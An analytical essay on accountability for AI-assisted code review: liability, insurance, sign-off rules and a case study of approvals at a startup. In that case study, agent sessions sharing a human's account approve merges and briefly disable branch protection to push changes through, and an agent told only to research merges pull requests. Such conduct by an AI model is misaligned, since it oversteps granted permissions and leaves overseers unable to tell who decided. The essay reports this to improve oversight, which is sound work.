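A loss can fall on several parties, who differ in what they can change and how much they can learn from a failure.

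| Who bears the loss | What they can change | Likely speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who merged the change | Their own testing and reading | Hours or days | Knows the change well, but sees too few failures to judge the model |
| Employer | Model, threshold, tests and scope | Days or weeks | Can measure results on its own code |
| Vendor | Training and default settings | Weeks or months | Sees many reviews, but may never hear about the faults |
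| Insurer | Premiums and conditions of cover | Often the next renewal | Sees claims and whatever the customer discloses |

The number of cases matters because serious faults are rare. Suppose one setting lets through bad changes 1% of the time and another 0.5%. Someone would have to follow about 4,700 approvals under each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer who merges ten changes a week would need nine years per setting. A company with 10,000 approvals a month would need two weeks, and OpenAI's reviewer, which handles more than 100,000 pull requests a day, would need just over an hour. All of them would then have to wait for the faults to surface.

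The developer is best placed to fix a particular change, and the employer is best placed to decide what the model may approve. The vendor can fix a weakness in the model for every customer at once, but only if customers report what went wrong.

### Warranties and insurance

A vendor may lose very little when its reviewer fails. At GitHub's lowest price of $0.19 a review, a customer with 10,000 reviews a month pays $22,800 a year. If a missed fault costs that customer $10 million and the customer leaves, the vendor's lost yearly revenue is less than a quarter of 1% of the customer's loss. The vendor may also lose other customers, as DeAngelo's discredited auditor would, but only if they hear about the failure and have a better vendor to switch to.

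The vendor would have a larger stake if it offered a warranty that paid for certain failures. If one approval in 100,000 led to a $50,000 claim, the warranty would cost the vendor an average of 50 cents per approval. That is more than twice the price of GitHub's cheapest review, but it would add only 2% to 3% to the price of Anthropic's Code Review, which Anthropic said cost $15 to $25 on average at launch. The vendor would also have a reason to refuse the riskiest changes or charge more for them.

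Vendors are more cautious in what they tell customers. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that the product may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". GitHub tells developers who use AI to write code that "once you commit code, you're responsible for it". Neither company promises in these statements to pay for a wrong verdict, and both encourage customers to see the risk as their own. The statements don't determine what a court would decide.

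Insurance could cover a loss too large for one company, but it could also make that company less careful. In the earlier example, $500 of testing cut the chance of a $10 million failure by half a percentage point and saved the company $50,000 on average. If an insurer pays everything above the first $50,000, the testing saves the company only $250 on average, so the company is better off skipping it. But the testing would save the insurer almost $50,000, so the insurer should require it or offer a lower premium to companies that do it.

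Shared blind spots would make such insurance harder to sell. If 1,000 insured companies each have an independent 0.5% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer can expect about five claims. If they all use the same model and attackers learn what it misses, the insurer might see no claims for years and then hundreds at once.

An insurer would also need to know whether its customers were meeting their policies' conditions. If a policy required a person to approve every payment change, for example, the insurer would need a record showing whether a person had approved each one.

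### Rules that make the author answerable

Some software projects already specify who is accountable for AI-assisted work. They tend to choose the person who submits or merges the change rather than the one who reviews it.

Every contribution to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code. This differs from a reviewer's approval, which is also called sign-off. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter has to review all AI-generated code, check that it meets the licence requirements, add their own line and take full responsibility. An AI assistant may find a bug, write a fix and test it, but it must never send anything itself.

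The developers had argued about what a sign-off should mean. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes a proposal by developer Steve Rostedt that the sign-off should also show that the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Al Viro wanted "somebody able to handle active questioning" about every change. But David Hildenbrand feared that submitters would pass his questions to the AI tool and send back its answers. Corbet doubted that writing the requirement down would stop people from submitting code they didn't understand, since maintainers had dealt with such people for years. The rule gives maintainers a person to question, but they still have to find out whether that person understands the code.

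The Claude Code team sums up its rule as "You land it, you own it" (a heading in Wang), where landing a change means merging it. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, explained the idea in a talk reported by the technical publisher O'Reilly. The engineer who opens a pull request is responsible for it from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release, and shouldn't count on colleagues to catch mistakes. Otherwise, Wu said, junior engineers would open many pull requests and leave senior engineers overwhelmed by AI-written code of uncertain quality.

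Under this rule, authors could no longer rely on colleagues, so the team needed an AI review they could trust. The team tested the review with different numbers of agents, compared how many bugs each version found, and chose one of the most thorough. The engineers' stake led to better reviews, though the models themselves had no stake. After a merge, the author and the engineer on call watch the release for problems.

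Ownership suits authors because they already know what the change is meant to do. In terms of the diligence condition, careful checking takes them less effort than it takes a stranger and does more to lower the chance of a fault. But authors also want their work to ship, and they can easily overlook their own mistakes.

InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era* describes a proposal by the speaker Artie Shevchenko that relies on code owners, the engineers who must approve every change to their part of the code. An owner who writes a change would notify the other owners, get an AI approval and merge without waiting for a colleague. Shevchenko says that the AI "rubberstamps" the change. The real safeguard is the owner's knowledge of the code, and owners would have something to lose if the company withdrew ownership after careless merges.

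Shevchenko argues that the policy works only if most of the team are owners, because otherwise the few owners would still spend their days reviewing everyone else's changes. A company can't make everyone an owner of a large codebase without lowering its standards, so the teams have to be small.

Companies can now set such rules in commercial products. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* lets a team decide how many people must approve each kind of change, require a person for sensitive code, and choose whether the change's author counts as that person. A team can also run the AI approver in observe mode, in which it posts its decisions but approves nothing. The team can then compare those decisions with its own reviewers' decisions.

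### The 71 approvals at Bashi AI

All these rules assume that the record shows who made a decision, but Manji (2026) found in *Who Approved This?* that it may not. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects clients' data, and had to explain how each code change reached its product. It chose to require that each change pass a set of tests and be approved by someone other than its author.

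Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. They had no GitHub accounts of their own and acted through Manji's. One session reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged the changes.

Manji compared GitHub's records of 786 pull requests, merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, with saved session logs. From 3 October, GitHub enforced the approval rule on the main code without interruption. In that time, the team merged 263 changes into it, excluding routine bot updates. Each change had an approval from a second account and a passing test on the exact version merged.

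| Valid approval came from | Pull request came from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | Another engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's account only, through an agent | An engineer's account, marked as agent-assisted | 57 |
| The lead's account only, through an agent | An engineer's account, with no such mark | 14 |

For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, yet GitHub's record looked like one person checking another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

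Manji personally decided some of the 71 approvals and told a session to pass them on, but left others to the session. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided each one. The approvals are therefore not proof that nobody looked at the changes.

AI may have made decisions in the other 192 merges too. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to block or approve, but didn't read every line. Without logs from the engineers' computers, Manji couldn't check how often agents had submitted the engineers' approvals.

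Sharing an account also let the agents change the rule. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helpers and restored it. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Every change to these settings that Manji found in the logs came from an agent session.

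Written instructions did not reliably constrain the agents. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two pull requests. The team wrote down 45 corrections for later sessions to follow, but had no technical means of enforcing 35 of them.

The evidence comes from one small company, which enforced the rule fully for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with AI help. But one case is enough to show that an approval record can be correct without showing who decided. That gap would also weaken any penalty, because if one of the 71 changes caused a serious failure, Bashi couldn't tell whether to correct the lead's judgement or the session's instructions.

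### Recording who decided

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, letting only people give the approvals that count, and recording who made the decision behind each approval. The agent must not be able to write that record, or it could falsely state that the lead had agreed. A person could instead approve from an account that no agent can use.

Separate accounts aren't enough, because the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. An agent could still comment or approve, but its approval wouldn't meet the requirement. Only people should be able to change the protection settings. Bashi had not put these measures in place three days after the study ended, so it provides no evidence of how well they work.

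The Claude Code team has a similar policy. According to paddo, it never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and it requires a person to approve changes to billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control its tests. If a company lets a model's approval count, as GitHub and Anthropic now allow, the model should at least approve under its own name.

A team also has to agree on what an approval means. At Bashi, one engineer approved two changes on condition that the authors first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes merged without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead of approving. Similarly, if a person's approval means they checked an agent's findings, the team shouldn't treat it as a promise that they read every line.

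### When the person named can't check

Even when the record is clear, the wrong person can get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even with little control over what it did, which protects the system and the company behind it.

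High volumes of AI-written code make this likely. The number of changes merged each day in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Wang. If a person spent ten minutes on each, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 625 people. If a company instead asked 20 people to approve everything, it would have their names on record but almost no human review.

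Threatening those 20 people wouldn't help, because each would have about 19 seconds per change, too little for care to make much difference. They could approve everything and hope nothing goes wrong, or block nearly everything. The company might also become less careful, because if it can blame an engineer and carry on as before, it has less reason to buy a better model or keep the existing one away from payments.

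Defenders of human responsibility can reply that an owner should answer for the system rather than for each verdict. As DeBardeleben puts it, "The deployer owns the deployment; the model is a component inside it." The head of a payments team can't read every change, but can decide whether the model may approve refunds, how many planted faults it has to catch first, and how quickly the team can undo a mistake. If the model missed 8% of planted faults and the head let it approve refunds anyway, or if nobody ran the test, it is fair to ask why.

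The difference matters in Manji's case. It would be unfair to blame a technical lead for misreading a change that an agent had approved without asking, but fair to ask why the agents could approve changes through the lead's account and switch off the rule meant to limit them. Unlike the two engineers who worked under that system, Manji had set it up and had the authority to change it.

A record of these choices is easier to keep than a record of 10,000 separate judgements. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file, kept with the code, that sets where Claude may approve changes and how many people a change needs. The system applies the strictest matching rule from the version in the main code, so an author can't loosen the policy in the same pull request it applies to. The repository also keeps the file's history. If the team lets only people approve changes to the policy, from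 accounts that agents can't use, that history will show who allowed the model to approve refunds, and when.

An owner who is responsible for a whole system can dismiss every failure as one of the few that the system was bound to let through. The company therefore has to set an acceptable failure rate in advance and give the owner enough money and authority to meet it. Without that money and authority, the owner can't buy a better reviewer or narrow the model's permissions, and is blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, like the engineer with 19 seconds per change.

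The owner also can't fully understand a very large program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. Wu still expected engineers to understand every line that an agent wrote for them. The team relies heavily on undoing mistakes quickly, which works well for a wrong product name but can't make stolen passwords secret again.

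A company can still hold a person responsible for each verdict on changes that could do lasting harm, provided it gives them enough time to review each change. If 200 of its 10,000 monthly changes involve payments or passwords, and each takes an hour to read properly, reviewing them would keep one or two engineers busy.
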